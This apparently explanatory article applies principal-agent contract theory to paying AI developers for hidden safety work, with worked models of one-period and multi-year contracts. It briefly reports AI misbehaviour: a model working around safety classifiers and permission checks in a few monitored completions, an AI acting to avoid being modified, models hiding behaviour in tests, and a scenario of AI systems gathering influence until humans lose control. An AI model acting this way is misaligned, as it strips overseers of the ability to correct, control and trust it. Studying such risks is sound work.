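# Dynamic principal-agent models of safety investment by AI developers

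## Why is it hard to pay an AI developer for safety work?

Economists use principal-agent models to study how to pay someone for work that the payer cannot observe. The principal wants the work done and sets the rewards or rules, and the agent chooses how much of the work to do. If the work is burdensome and the principal cannot see how much gets done, the agent has a reason to do less than it promised, a problem called moral hazard. The textbook agents are employees, managers and insured drivers. In AI safety, the agent is a firm that develops AI models, and the work is training-time safety work, meaning the effort and compute the firm puts into making a model safe before release.

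AI developers do much of their safety work inside the company, months before release. Its results, if anyone can see them at all, emerge over the years in which people use the model. Economists have dynamic models for such cases, in which early effort affects outcomes over many periods. These models build on a simpler problem with a single period, which already shows why paying for safety work is difficult.

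### One model, from training to use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stronger and weaker safeguards, in September 2026. *System Card* (2026), the accompanying technical report, gives a fair idea of where safety work happens. Staff first clean and filter the data the model will learn from. After the model has learned from this data, post-training moves its behaviour towards values that Anthropic has written down in a document it calls a constitution. Contract workers help by choosing between answers and by trying to make the model misbehave.

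Anthropic then tested whether the model could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon, how well it attacks software, whether it complies with harmful requests, and whether it deceives users or evades oversight. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and outside groups such as the evaluation organisation METR ran others. Once the model is in use, classifiers block certain requests about biology and hacking, and monitoring systems review its actions. Monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions monitored.

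Even an auditor with full access to an AI developer's books would have to use judgement to decide which hours and chips count as safety work. Anthropic has published two figures, both for computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, as did about 12 percent of the compute behind research that AI carried out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. It also acknowledged that some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Google DeepMind (2025) says its safety training and capability development go together.

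Safety work can also be costly because it delays models. OpenAI held back a new model in late September 2026 after the model did poorly in safety evaluations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic has delayed training a model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Such delays are expensive for Anthropic, which spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

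Some of the benefits of safety work go to people who don't pay for it. Customers gain directly when post-training makes a model less likely to claim falsely that it finished a task, and they will presumably pay more for such a model. But when a classifier blocks a request for help with a cyberattack, the benefit goes to a stranger who never bought anything, and customers may lose, since Anthropic's classifiers also block some harmless requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that private firms have less incentive to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

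The developer also doesn't always know how good its own safety work was. According to Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'*, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned that models sometimes acquire capabilities in training that nobody discovers until after deployment. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback to its models, which it had been running without its bioweapon filters. It later raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A principal who had paid based on the February report would have paid for some protection that did not exist.

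### Who could pay, and with what

A regulator has the widest choice of instruments. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but they cut the profits from adopting AI and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but someone has to fund them. Regulators do not always use penalties. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

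Customers provide an AI developer's revenue and can leave. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported, and neither had a long-term contract. They can therefore credibly threaten to leave, but they also have no agreement through which they could reward Anthropic in 2028 for safety work it did in 2026.

Investors can withhold capital or ask for a say in how the firm spends it. Anthropic's investors have little say because the founders control most decisions through a special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi expects this arrangement to last indefinitely. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the returns on safety spending are unclear, though it believes the market will reward such spending.

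An insurer can refuse cover, charge more for it, or make it conditional on precautions. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects insurers of frontier AI to monitor developers, model the risks and advise on preventing losses, as insurers have done in nuclear power. How much of this they do depends on what they insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours an insurance mandate for frontier AI that is narrow and deep over one that is broad and shallow.

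The last candidate is a funder, which pays for the work itself. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes that the state redirect research tax credits towards safety and penalise firms that do not comply. But a tax credit rewards spending, and a firm that can choose which of its compute to label as safety can raise its reported safety spending without making anything safer.

All of them can tie money only to things that are verifiable, meaning that one side could prove them to a court or some other enforcer.

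### The one-period problem

Suppose the developer chooses between high safety effort, which costs it $c$, and low effort, which costs nothing extra. After release an outcome $y$ appears, for example a year of use with or without a serious failure. The outcome has probability $p_H(y)$ after high effort and $p_L(y)$ after low effort. The principal sees $y$ and does not see the effort, so all it can promise is a payment $t(y)$ that depends on the outcome. A principal that wants high effort looks for the cheapest promise that gets it:

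$$\min_{t}\ \sum_y p_H(y)\,t(y)$$

subject to

$$\sum_y p_H(y)\,v(t(y)) - c \;\ge\; \bar u \qquad \text{(participation)}$$

$$\sum_y p_H(y)\,v(t(y)) - c \;\ge\; \sum_y p_L(y)\,v(t(y)) \qquad \text{(incentive)}$$

Here $v$ is the value the developer puts on money and $\bar u$ is what it would get without the contract. The participation constraint requires that the developer do at least as well with the contract as without it. The incentive constraint requires that it do at least as well by choosing high effort as by shirking. If the principal could observe effort, it could pay only for high effort and drop the incentive constraint. The best outcome is called the first best when effort is observable and the second best when it is hidden.

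Limited liability is a cap on what the developer can lose, usually its own assets, and it sets a lower bound on $t(y)$. Commitment is the ability to bind oneself now to an action one may later prefer not to take. The principal needs it because the payment falls due after the developer has done the work, when a principal that considers only this deal gains nothing by paying.

Take the simplest case, in which the developer is risk-neutral (it cares only about expected money, so $v(t)=t$) and the outcome is either a serious failure or none. If the chance of failure is $q_H$ after high effort and $q_L$ after low effort, the incentive constraint becomes

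$$t_{\text{no failure}} - t_{\text{failure}} \;\ge\; \frac{c}{q_L - q_H}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety work costs the developer 100 million dollars and lowers the chance of a serious failure in a year from 2 percent to 1 percent. For the work to be worthwhile to the developer, its pay must differ by at least 10 billion dollars between a year with a serious failure and a year without one. The principal can create this difference with a bonus, a penalty or both, but cannot reduce it. The difference must be this large because the outcome is such weak evidence of effort. Economists measure the strength of this evidence with the likelihood ratio, the probability of an outcome under low effort divided by its probability under high effort. For a year without a serious failure, the ratio is 0.98/0.99, which is close to one, so such a year is almost no evidence that the developer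 did the work.

Hidden effort also lets the developer keep money that the principal would rather not pay. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, use a small example that translates easily to a developer. Results can be worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal, and the developer has three options:

| Safety work | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 |
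|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Thorough | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Thorough work yields 6 on average and costs the developer 2, so its surplus is 4, compared with 3 for ordinary work. A principal that could see the work would pay 2 for thorough work and keep 4. If it cannot see the work and can never take money from the developer, the best it can do is pay 3 for the top result and nothing otherwise. The developer's expected pay is then 2.5 for thorough work and 1.5 for ordinary work. Both leave it with 0.5 after costs, and by the usual convention an indifferent developer picks what the principal prefers. The principal keeps 3.5, which is 0.5 less than if it could see the work. The developer receives that 0.5 as a rent, which is pay beyond what it would have accepted for the same work if the principal could see it.

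### A case in which hidden effort costs nothing

Yoo and Giannetti (2024), in *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI*, apply the textbook model to AI developers and reach a surprisingly cheerful result. In their set-up a user pays a developer to align an AI system with ethical principles. The developer chooses high or low alignment effort $e$ at a cost $g(e)$, with the high level costing more. The user then receives an observable benefit $\pi$, and high effort shifts the whole distribution of $\pi$ upwards: for any given level, a benefit below it becomes no more likely. (They also state this ranking for the densities, which cannot be right, since both densities integrate to one. Their main result does not need it.)

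If the user can observe the effort, it names the level it wants and pays for it. A risk-averse developer gets a fixed fee, since there is no point in exposing it to luck. If the effort is hidden, a fixed fee gives the developer no reason to work, and the fee has to vary with results. One would expect this to cost something, and for a risk-averse developer it does. But Yoo and Giannetti show that when the developer is risk-neutral the user can do exactly as well as if it saw everything. The contract is

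$$w(\pi) = \pi - \alpha .$$

The developer receives the entire benefit of the system and hands the user a fixed sum $\alpha$. It now chooses effort to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid e] - \alpha - g(e).$$

Since $\alpha$ does not depend on effort, the developer's choice of effort also maximises the joint surplus of user and developer. The developer bears the whole result, including any losses caused by shirking. The user sets $\alpha$ as high as the developer will accept, $\alpha^* = \mathbb{E}[\pi \mid e^*] - g(e^*) - \bar u$, and collects it whatever the outcome. Economists call this selling the project to the agent.

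In the table's example with $\alpha$ = 4, thorough work leaves the developer with 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 on average, and ordinary work leaves it with 4 − 4 − 1 = −1. The developer therefore works thoroughly, and the user gets the full 4 instead of 3.5. But when the result is worth only 1, which happens one time in six even after thorough work, the developer has to pay the user 3 on top of its costs. Limited liability rules this out if the developer does not have the 3. For an AI system whose worst result is a disaster, the payment could exceed everything the firm owns.

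The contract also needs a $\pi$ that both sides can measure and prove by the time they settle accounts. A hospital, for example, would probably struggle to prove in court what a well-aligned model had been worth to it compared with a poorly aligned one, partly because some of the results would not have arrived yet.

A contract between the user and the developer can also neglect harm to outsiders. Suppose that thorough work in the table costs 3.5 instead, and that the mediocre result does damage worth 6 to outsiders. If the user and developer count only their own gains, they prefer ordinary work, which gives them a joint surplus of 3, to thorough work, which gives them 2.5. Thorough work would reduce the harm to outsiders by 2 on average and the joint surplus by only 0.5, but neither party has a reason to choose it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models investment by firms that provide AI agents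 and similarly concludes that the provider captures only part of the social value of lower risk and invests too little when platforms or third parties bear some of the harm.

Yoo and Giannetti also assume a single user, whereas a developer trains one model for everybody. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. If one of them paid for better post-training, the rest would benefit too, so each would rather wait for another to pay.

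Yoo and Giannetti stress that users share responsibility for ethical AI, by following the design specifications and watching how the system behaves. Under their contract, however, the user receives $\alpha$ regardless of $\pi$, and so gains nothing by taking care. A contract that pays the developer only a share of the result would give the user a stake in it, but would lose some of the gain. In the survey by Dütting and colleagues, the best such contract leaves the principal with 3.

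The result is still correct, and it is a useful benchmark because it shows that hidden effort alone does not make safety work hard to pay for. The difficulty arises when hidden effort is combined with another problem, such as limited assets, results that nobody can prove, or victims who have no say in the contract.

### The firm as agent and the AI system as agent

Most writing that applies principal-agent theory to AI treats the AI system, not its developer, as the agent, and the system's designer or user as the principal. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a designer's reward function for an AI system to a contract. Contracts are nearly always incomplete because the parties cannot foresee or describe every situation, or cannot prove to an enforcer what happened. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so a system trained on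 one may earn a high reward while serving its designers poorly.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out the important limit of this parallel, which is that a human agent arrives with its own interests, while the designer sets an AI system's goals, at least at first. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* makes the related point that training can modify an AI's utility function in response to its actions, which most economic models do not allow. It adds that an AI that is aware of this may act to avoid being modified.

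Regulators and customers cannot retrain a company the way a developer retrains a model. They have to take its desire for profit, and whatever else its owners care about, as given and change its incentives. But a company owns property and signs contracts, so ordinary contract law applies to it. The developer is both the principal of its model and the agent of those who want the model to be safe. Problems between the developer and its model make outcomes a noisier signal of the developer's effort. If a developer works hard on alignment and the model still hides its behaviour in tests, the outcome looks much like negligence from outside.

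### Do agency models apply to AI at all?

A debate that culminated in 2020 cast doubt on this, again with the AI system as the agent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which people delegate more and more to AI systems that pursue imperfect proxies or seek influence, until humans have lost control of events. The economist Robin Hanson interpreted this as an agency failure. He argued that, on this reading, AI systems would have to extract enormous rents, and that the economic literature gives no reason to expect rents that large. Christiano replied that he expected only typical rents. The loss in his scenario comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have gathered, and agency models describe how much an agent can extract but not what it does with it afterwards.

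Hidden effort need not leave the agent any rent if the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent has no other protection. In the table above, the developer earns a rent of 0.5 only because the principal can never take money from the developer.

Another objection was that nearly all agency models leave out the kind of accident Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky describe, in which the danger is an action the designer never thought of. The principal in these models knows everything the agent could do, so the modest rents in them are no evidence against this danger. A few economists have built models in which the principal is unaware of some of the agent's possible actions. Sceptics found these models uninformative because the bad result follows almost immediately from that assumption. Defenders replied that people learn from supply and demand even though it is also a simple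 model.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, raised the objection most relevant to contracts. Agency models assume that someone enforces the contract, but no court or police force may be able to enforce one against a sufficiently advanced AI. One reply was that people would stop using systems if they could enforce nothing against them. Another was that an AI system's "contract" is only a metaphor for the motivation its makers give it, so no court is needed to enforce it.

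Armstrong's objection is much weaker when the agent is the developer, because a court can fine a company or seize its assets. Some difficulty remains, since the court has to be able to establish what the company did, and the company has to own enough to pay. The problem of unforeseen actions applies almost unchanged, because neither the developer nor its regulator can list in advance every way a new AI model might fail. The complaint that principal-agent models are brittle also still applies. Dütting and colleagues note that small errors in the assumed costs and probabilities can change the optimal contract, and that the optimal contract may even pay the agent less for a better result. Conclusions from these models therefore hold under their stated assumptions, which need to be checked against AI developers each time.

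### What economists have written for AI developers so far

As of early December 2026, no contract model appears to cover an AI developer whose hidden safety effort affects outcomes over many periods. Searches of arXiv, and web searches for NBER and SSRN working papers, found none. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which reviews contract models for AI systems, describes the existing ones as one-shot or limited to a single service.

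The closest papers each cover part of this problem. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) models a provider with hidden actions and a customer who can stop at any time, but it concerns the quality of a running service, not what happened in training. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later AI model less dangerous, but nobody hides effort and the share of compute that goes to safety is fixed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), the regulator cannot see what developers believe about the risks, which is a different problem from being unable to see their work. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how liability and the timing of release fit together, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how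 firms in a race divide their resources between speed and safety.

The closest work in structure is an undergraduate thesis from Buenos Aires, *Asimetría de Información e Inteligencia Artificial* (Guastavino and Lardizabal, 2022). It combines hidden information with moral hazard and adds a catastrophic future cost that depends on what the agent does today. Only general contract theory, which economists developed with other agents in mind, covers effort with lasting effects and contracts that run as long as those effects do.

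## How does a contract reward effort made once, when results arrive over years?

In the simplest model of lasting effort, the agent works only once. Hopenhayn and Jarque (2007), in *Moral Hazard and Persistence*, assume that the agent chooses high or low effort at the start of a contract, and that this choice sets the odds of good and bad outcomes until the contract ends. They had in mind employees who build up skills early in a job and chief executives whose decisions affect a firm for years. The timing also suits a developer that does its safety work during training, then releases the model and observes how it behaves.

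### The contract problem

Suppose the contract runs for $T$ years. High effort reduces the developer's utility by $e_H$ and low effort by $e_L$. Each year brings an outcome, and $y^t$ is the record of outcomes up to year $t$. The principal promises a payment $c(y^t)$ for each year, which can depend on the full record so far. (The one-period problem used $c$ for the cost of effort.) The developer values a payment at $u(c)$, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so it dislikes risk. The principal is risk-neutral. Both discount the future by a factor $\beta$ per year and commit to the contract for its full length. The developer cannot save.

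The principal looks for the cheapest payments that get high effort:

$$\min_{c}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{y^t}\beta^{t-1}\,c(y^t)\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{y^t}\beta^{t-1}u(c(y^t))\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)-e_H\ \ge\ U \qquad\text{(participation)}$$

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{y^t}\beta^{t-1}u(c(y^t))\left[\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)-\Pr(y^t\mid e_L)\right]\ \ge\ e_H-e_L \qquad\text{(incentive)}$$

where $U$ is what the developer could get elsewhere. As in the one-period problem, a principal that could see effort would pay a fixed amount, here the same every year. When effort is hidden, pay has to vary with the record.

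To see how, suppose the principal gives the developer one more small unit of utility after one particular record. This costs $1/u'(c)$ in money, and the principal pays it with probability $\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)$. In return, the participation constraint loosens by $\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)$ and the incentive constraint by $\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)-\Pr(y^t\mid e_L)$. In the cheapest contract the cost and the gain balance. Dividing both by $\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)$ gives

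$$\frac{1}{u'(c(y^t))}=\lambda+\mu\left[1-LR(y^t)\right],\qquad LR(y^t)=\frac{\Pr(y^t\mid e_L)}{\Pr(y^t\mid e_H)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive numbers, the amounts the principal would save if the participation and incentive constraints were slightly looser. $LR$ is the likelihood ratio of the whole record. Since $1/u'(c)$ rises with pay, a record with a higher likelihood ratio always leads to lower pay. Pay depends on nothing else in the record, so two records with the same ratio lead to the same pay even if one covers two years and the other seven.

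Dynamic contract problems are usually hard because the agent makes a new choice in every period. Here the developer chooses once and looks at the whole contract when it does so. Hopenhayn and Jarque can therefore treat the problem as a one-period problem with a great many possible outcomes. Each record of each length counts as one outcome, with weight

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{T}}\,\beta^{t-1}\Pr(y^t\mid e).$$

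These weights add up to one, like ordinary probabilities. A five-year contract with two possible outcomes a year has 62 such records, and the payment rule for each is the same as in the one-period case.

A bad outcome should reduce pay only if it is evidence of low effort. But a careful AI developer may report more incidents than a careless one because it monitors its model more closely, and in that case the optimal contract pays more after a reported incident.

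The same mathematics also applies when a principal wants to pick a good developer. If developers know how safe their methods are and outsiders do not, Hopenhayn and Jarque can find the cheapest contract that only the safer developers would sign just by relabeling the terms of the two constraints.

### How pay changes from year to year

If the developer did the work, the likelihood ratio is not expected to rise or fall from one year to the next:

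$$\sum_{y_{t+1}}\Pr(y_{t+1}\mid y^t,e_H)\,LR(y^t,y_{t+1})=LR(y^t).$$

The probabilities under high effort cancel and leave those under low effort, which add up to one. Combined with the pay rule, this gives

$$\frac{1}{u'(c(y^t))}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{u'(c(y^{t+1}))}\,\middle|\,y^t,e_H\right].$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In *Repeated Moral Hazard* (*Econometrica*, 1985), William Rogerson showed that the reciprocal of the agent's marginal utility of income is a martingale under the optimal contract. His model has two periods, and the agent chooses effort anew in each.

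Georgiadis proves in *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems* that, under the cheapest contract, giving the agent a unit of utility costs the principal as much this year as the principal expects it to cost next year. Suppose the principal takes a little utility from the agent this year and returns the same amount next year, whatever happens next year. The agent's total utility does not change, so its incentives do not either. If the principal could save money this way, or by doing the reverse, the original contract was not the cheapest one.

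The contract deliberately leaves the developer with little to fall back on, so that later rewards and punishments matter more to it. The developer would therefore like to save part of its early pay. An employer could perhaps assume that an employee has no savings, but a company has cash reserves and can raise capital, and either would soften the later punishments.

More can be said if each year's outcome is independent of the others and is either an incident or no incident. Let the yearly chance of an incident be $q_H$ after high effort and $q_L$ after low effort. If the developer worked, the likelihood ratio in year $t$ has variance

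$$v_t=\hat E^{\,t}-1,\qquad \hat E=\frac{q_L^2}{q_H}+\frac{(1-q_L)^2}{1-q_H}.$$

Whenever effort affects results, $\hat E$ is greater than one, so $v_t$ grows every year, by a larger amount each time. A longer record better distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, so the principal puts most of the incentive into the later years. In a four-period example with logarithmic utility, Hopenhayn and Jarque find that the standard deviation of pay rises from 30 percent of average pay in the first period to 63 percent in the fourth.

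When incidents are independent, their order doesn't matter, so in year five an incident from year one counts as much as one that has just happened.

### An example with frequent and rare incidents

The size of these effects is easiest to see with $u(c)=\sqrt{c}$ and no discounting. Then $1/u'(c)=2\sqrt{c}$, and the pay rule makes the developer's utility a straight-line function of the likelihood ratio:

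$$\sqrt{c(y^t)}=a+b\left[1-LR(y^t)\right].$$

The participation constraint fixes $a=(U+e_H)/T$. Writing $\Delta e$ for $e_H-e_L$, the incentive constraint fixes $b=\Delta e/(v_1+\dots+v_T)$. The principal's expected cost is then

$$T a^2+\frac{(\Delta e)^2}{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_T}.$$

The first term is what the principal would pay if it could see effort, so the second is the extra cost of hidden effort. *Unobservable Persistent Productivity and Long Term Contracts* (Hopenhayn and Jarque, 2009) derives the version with discounting and corrects some errors in the earlier paper's formulas. In Hopenhayn and Jarque's four-period example, the contract costs 5.03 when effort is hidden and 4.87 when it is visible.

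The formula holds only if no payment is negative, a condition that is hardest to satisfy when an incident occurs every year. The numbers below assume $\Delta e=1$.

| Yearly chance of an incident (high effort, low effort) | Length of contract | Extra cost | Cut in utility after the worst record | Normal yearly pay needed to allow that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 1 year | 2.25 | 4.5 | 20 |
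| 10%, 30% | 5 years | 0.08 | 19.9 | 394 |
| 0.1%, 0.3% | 1 year | 250 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 0.1%, 0.3% | 5 years | 17 | 4,008 | 16 million |

Careless training triples the risk in both cases, but in the second case incidents are a hundred times rarer and hidden effort is over a hundred times as expensive. Longer contracts cost less and have harsher worst punishments.

Take the frequent incidents over five years and a developer whose normal pay is 400 a year. In the first year it gets 401 without an incident and 393 with one. By the fifth year its pay depends on the number of incidents so far:

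| Incidents in five years | Chance after high effort | Chance after low effort | Likelihood ratio | Pay in year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 17% | 0.28 | 402 |
| 1 | 33% | 36% | 1.10 | 400 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 31% | 4.2 | 389 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 13% | 16 | 351 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.8% | 63 | 222 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 243 | 0.02 |

A single incident hardly affects a developer's pay, because careful developers have one almost as often as careless ones. A developer that has five incidents loses almost all its pay for that year, but this happens to only one careful developer in 100,000. Over the five years, the principal pays about 40 to cover the cost of the effort, and only 0.08 more because it can't observe that effort.

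The table also shows that a developer with four clean years loses less than 3 by having an incident in the fifth. The loss can be this small only because the developer has no more effort to make. If safety work remained in year five, a developer with four clean years would have little reason to do it.

With rare incidents, the extra cost falls from 250 to 17 for two reasons. Spreading the reward or punishment over five years of pay would lower it to 50 even if the record stopped after the first year, because a risk-averse developer minds several small cuts less than one big one. The other four years of evidence lower it from 50 to 17.

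The punishment of 4,008 adds little to the incentive. It applies only after five incidents in five years, which would happen to a careful developer about once in a quadrillion contracts. Nearly all the incentive comes from the first incident, which cuts the developer's utility by about 33 in each remaining year, compared with a cut of 500 in the one-year contract.

### Longer and stronger effects

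One of Hopenhayn and Jarque's two measures of persistence is duration, the number of periods in which effort still affects outcomes. After those periods, the likelihood ratio stops changing, and pay stays at the level set by past outcomes. A longer duration gives the principal more evidence about effort, which cannot hurt the principal, who can always ignore it. In a four-period example with logarithmic utility, the average cost falls from 2.73 times the first best when effort affects only the first period to 1.32 times when it affects all four. In the five-year example with frequent incidents, the extra cost is 0.45 if effort affects only the first year, 0.21 for two years, 0.13 for three, 0.10 for four and 0.08 for all five.

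Intensity is how strongly effort affects outcomes while it lasts. Hopenhayn and Jarque make each year's odds a weighted average,

$$\alpha_t\,q_e+(1-\alpha_t)\,\bar q,$$

where $q_e$ depends on effort, $\bar q$ does not, and a lower $\alpha_t$ means a weaker effect. Weaker effects always make the contract dearer. When $\alpha_t$ shrinks by a tenth each period in the logarithmic example, the cost rises from 1.32 to 1.48 times the first best.

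In the proof, a principal with the clearer record could add random noise to it and then offer the contract that suits the noisier record, so it can do at least as well as a principal who has only the noisier record. It can do better by leaving the noise out, because the developer dislikes the added randomness and would accept a smaller payment without it.

### Why the extra cost can almost vanish

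Hopenhayn and Jarque also prove that the principal can bring the extra cost as close to zero as it likes if the contract never ends, results are independent across years and the effect of effort never fades. Their proof uses a much cruder contract than the optimal one. This contract pays a flat amount in years when the likelihood ratio is below a threshold $L$, and a very low amount in years when it is above.

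A record above the threshold is more than $L$ times as likely after low effort as after high effort. If a careful developer expects to lose $X$ units of utility to the punishment, a careless one therefore expects to lose more than $LX$. The incentive constraint requires a difference of $\Delta e$ between the two, so

$$X<\frac{\Delta e}{L-1}.$$

With a threshold of 101, the principal has to compensate a careful developer for an expected loss of at most 1 percent of $\Delta e$. A higher threshold reduces this loss further, but the developer then crosses the threshold less often, so the punishment for crossing it has to be harsher. The proof assumes that there is no limit to how badly off the principal can make the developer. The economist James Mirrlees found the same result for one-period contracts in 1974.

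Square-root utility limits how harsh a contract can be, because utility cannot fall below zero. A developer whose normal pay is 400 can just bear the five-year contract above, but a six-year contract built on the same formula would require a penalty worse than losing all of that pay.

When payments have a floor, discounting matters as well. In the numerical examples of the 2009 paper, long contracts came very close to the first best when $\beta\hat E$ was above one, meaning that evidence grew faster than the future lost value. When $\beta\hat E$ was below one, the cost soon settled at a higher level. For the frequent incidents, $\hat E$ is 1.44, so any ordinary discount rate keeps the product above one. For the rare ones, $\hat E$ is 1.004, so the discount rate would have to be below 0.4 percent a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless contract would have an extra cost of at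 least 0.58, which is far below 250 but requires a record that goes on forever.

### A firm that cares about money and time

Hopenhayn and Jarque's agent dislikes risk but is as patient as the principal. A firm with many shareholders may instead be fairly tolerant of risk but impatient for money. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies how long a principal should make an impatient agent wait for payment. Waiting longer produces more evidence about the agent's effort, but the agent values late payments less than they cost the principal.

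If the agent is risk-neutral and can lose nothing beyond its pay, their 2019 working paper shows that the principal should pay only after the best possible record. With incidents that careless work makes more likely, this is a clean record. If the agent also has poor alternatives elsewhere, the principal needs only a single payment date. Suppose incidents arrive at a constant rate of $q_H$ or $q_L$ a year, and the developer's discount rate exceeds the principal's by $\Delta r$. The evidence in a clean record of length $t$ is

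$$I(t)=1-e^{-(q_L-q_H)t},$$

and the principal should wait until $I'(t)/I(t)$, the growth rate of this evidence, has fallen to $\Delta r$.

If $\Delta r$ is 5 percentage points and the rates are 0.1 and 0.3 incidents a year, the developer waits eight years for its bonus, and the principal pays 1.9 times the cost of the extra effort in present value. With rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the wait is about 20 years and the principal pays 69 times that cost. The bonus has to be this large because the principal can withhold it but cannot punish the developer further. In the second case, the developer values its pay at 26 times the cost of the effort, so about 25 times the cost is rent. About 43 times the cost benefits nobody, because the impatient developer values delayed pay at less than it costs the principal. So the near-first-best result is a poor guide to firms with limited liability when incidents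 are rare.

Watching many independent cases at once can shorten the wait. Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2009), in *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard*, study a mortgage lender that can screen borrowers carefully or carelessly before it sells the loans. Investors should buy the loans as a pool and pay the lender once, after a waiting period with no defaults at all. For $N$ loans the wait is

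$$t_0=\frac{1}{N(q_L-q_H)}\log\frac{a_0+C}{a_0},$$

where the $q$s are now yearly default rates, $C$ is the cost of careful screening and $a_0$ is the lender's gain after that cost. For realistic mortgages the wait comes to about a year, although the loans last far longer.

If $a_0$ equals $C$ and the rates are 0.001 and 0.003, a single loan would take 347 years and a pool of a hundred would take three and a half. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues assume that, for a given level of effort, one default does not make another more likely. That assumption does not fit an AI developer with thousands of customers, because they all use the same model and one hidden flaw can cause trouble for many of them at once. A hundred customers are therefore much weaker evidence of effort than a hundred mortgages.

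### From the model to AI developers

Developers often replace their models within months. In the example with rare incidents and five years of pay, the extra cost is 17 if the model stays in use for all five years, 50 if the developer retires it after one year, and about 100 if the developer retires it after six months. Retiring a model also ends most of the harm it can do, but it leaves the principal with fewer results on which to base pay.

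Patches and new safeguards lower the rate of incidents. Suppose the yearly chance of a rare incident is the average of two rates, one set by the original training and the other by later patches and safeguards, and that the second is 0.2 percent however the developer trained the model. The chance is then 0.15 percent after high effort and 0.25 percent after low effort, and the extra cost over five years rises from 17 to about 100. Good patches make people safer, but they also make it harder to tell whether the original training was good.

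Customers also make the incident record harder to interpret. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that build products on a model can do further safety training of their own. The paper assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents because the provider does not fully control this training or how the firms deploy the model. A contract based on incidents would have to separate the provider's mistakes from those of its customers.

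The assumption that years are independent may be the least realistic. Suppose that careful training produces a flawed model 10 percent of the time and careless training 30 percent, and that a flawed model has an incident every year while a sound one never does. The first year then reveals whether the model is flawed, so later years add no information and the likelihood ratio never rises above 3. With five years of pay, the extra cost is 0.45, compared with 0.08 if incidents were independent across years. Hopenhayn and Jarque note that the highest possible likelihood ratio limits how close their crude contract can get to the first best. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since users keep finding new ways to use them and new flaws come to light.

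Developers also keep working on safety after release and carry some of that work over to their next model. They could therefore plan to do less now and make up for it later. Hopenhayn and Jarque rule out this joint deviation by allowing effort only once.

Finally, a principal has to promise the pay and keep the promise. Customers without long-term contracts, such as Anthropic's two largest in 2025, have made no such promise. Even if a principal had made one, both sides would gain by switching to a flat payment once the developer has trained the model, because variation in pay can then no longer affect the developer's effort and only exposes it to risk. A developer that expects this switch has no reason to make the effort.

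## What changes when earlier safety work carries over to later models?

A developer that works on safety over several years can skimp on one model and try to catch up on the next, or work hard once and then rely on that work for later models. A contract that makes each single act of shirking unprofitable can still fail to prevent this kind of joint deviation, in which the developer plans its shirking across several periods.

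### Skimping twice

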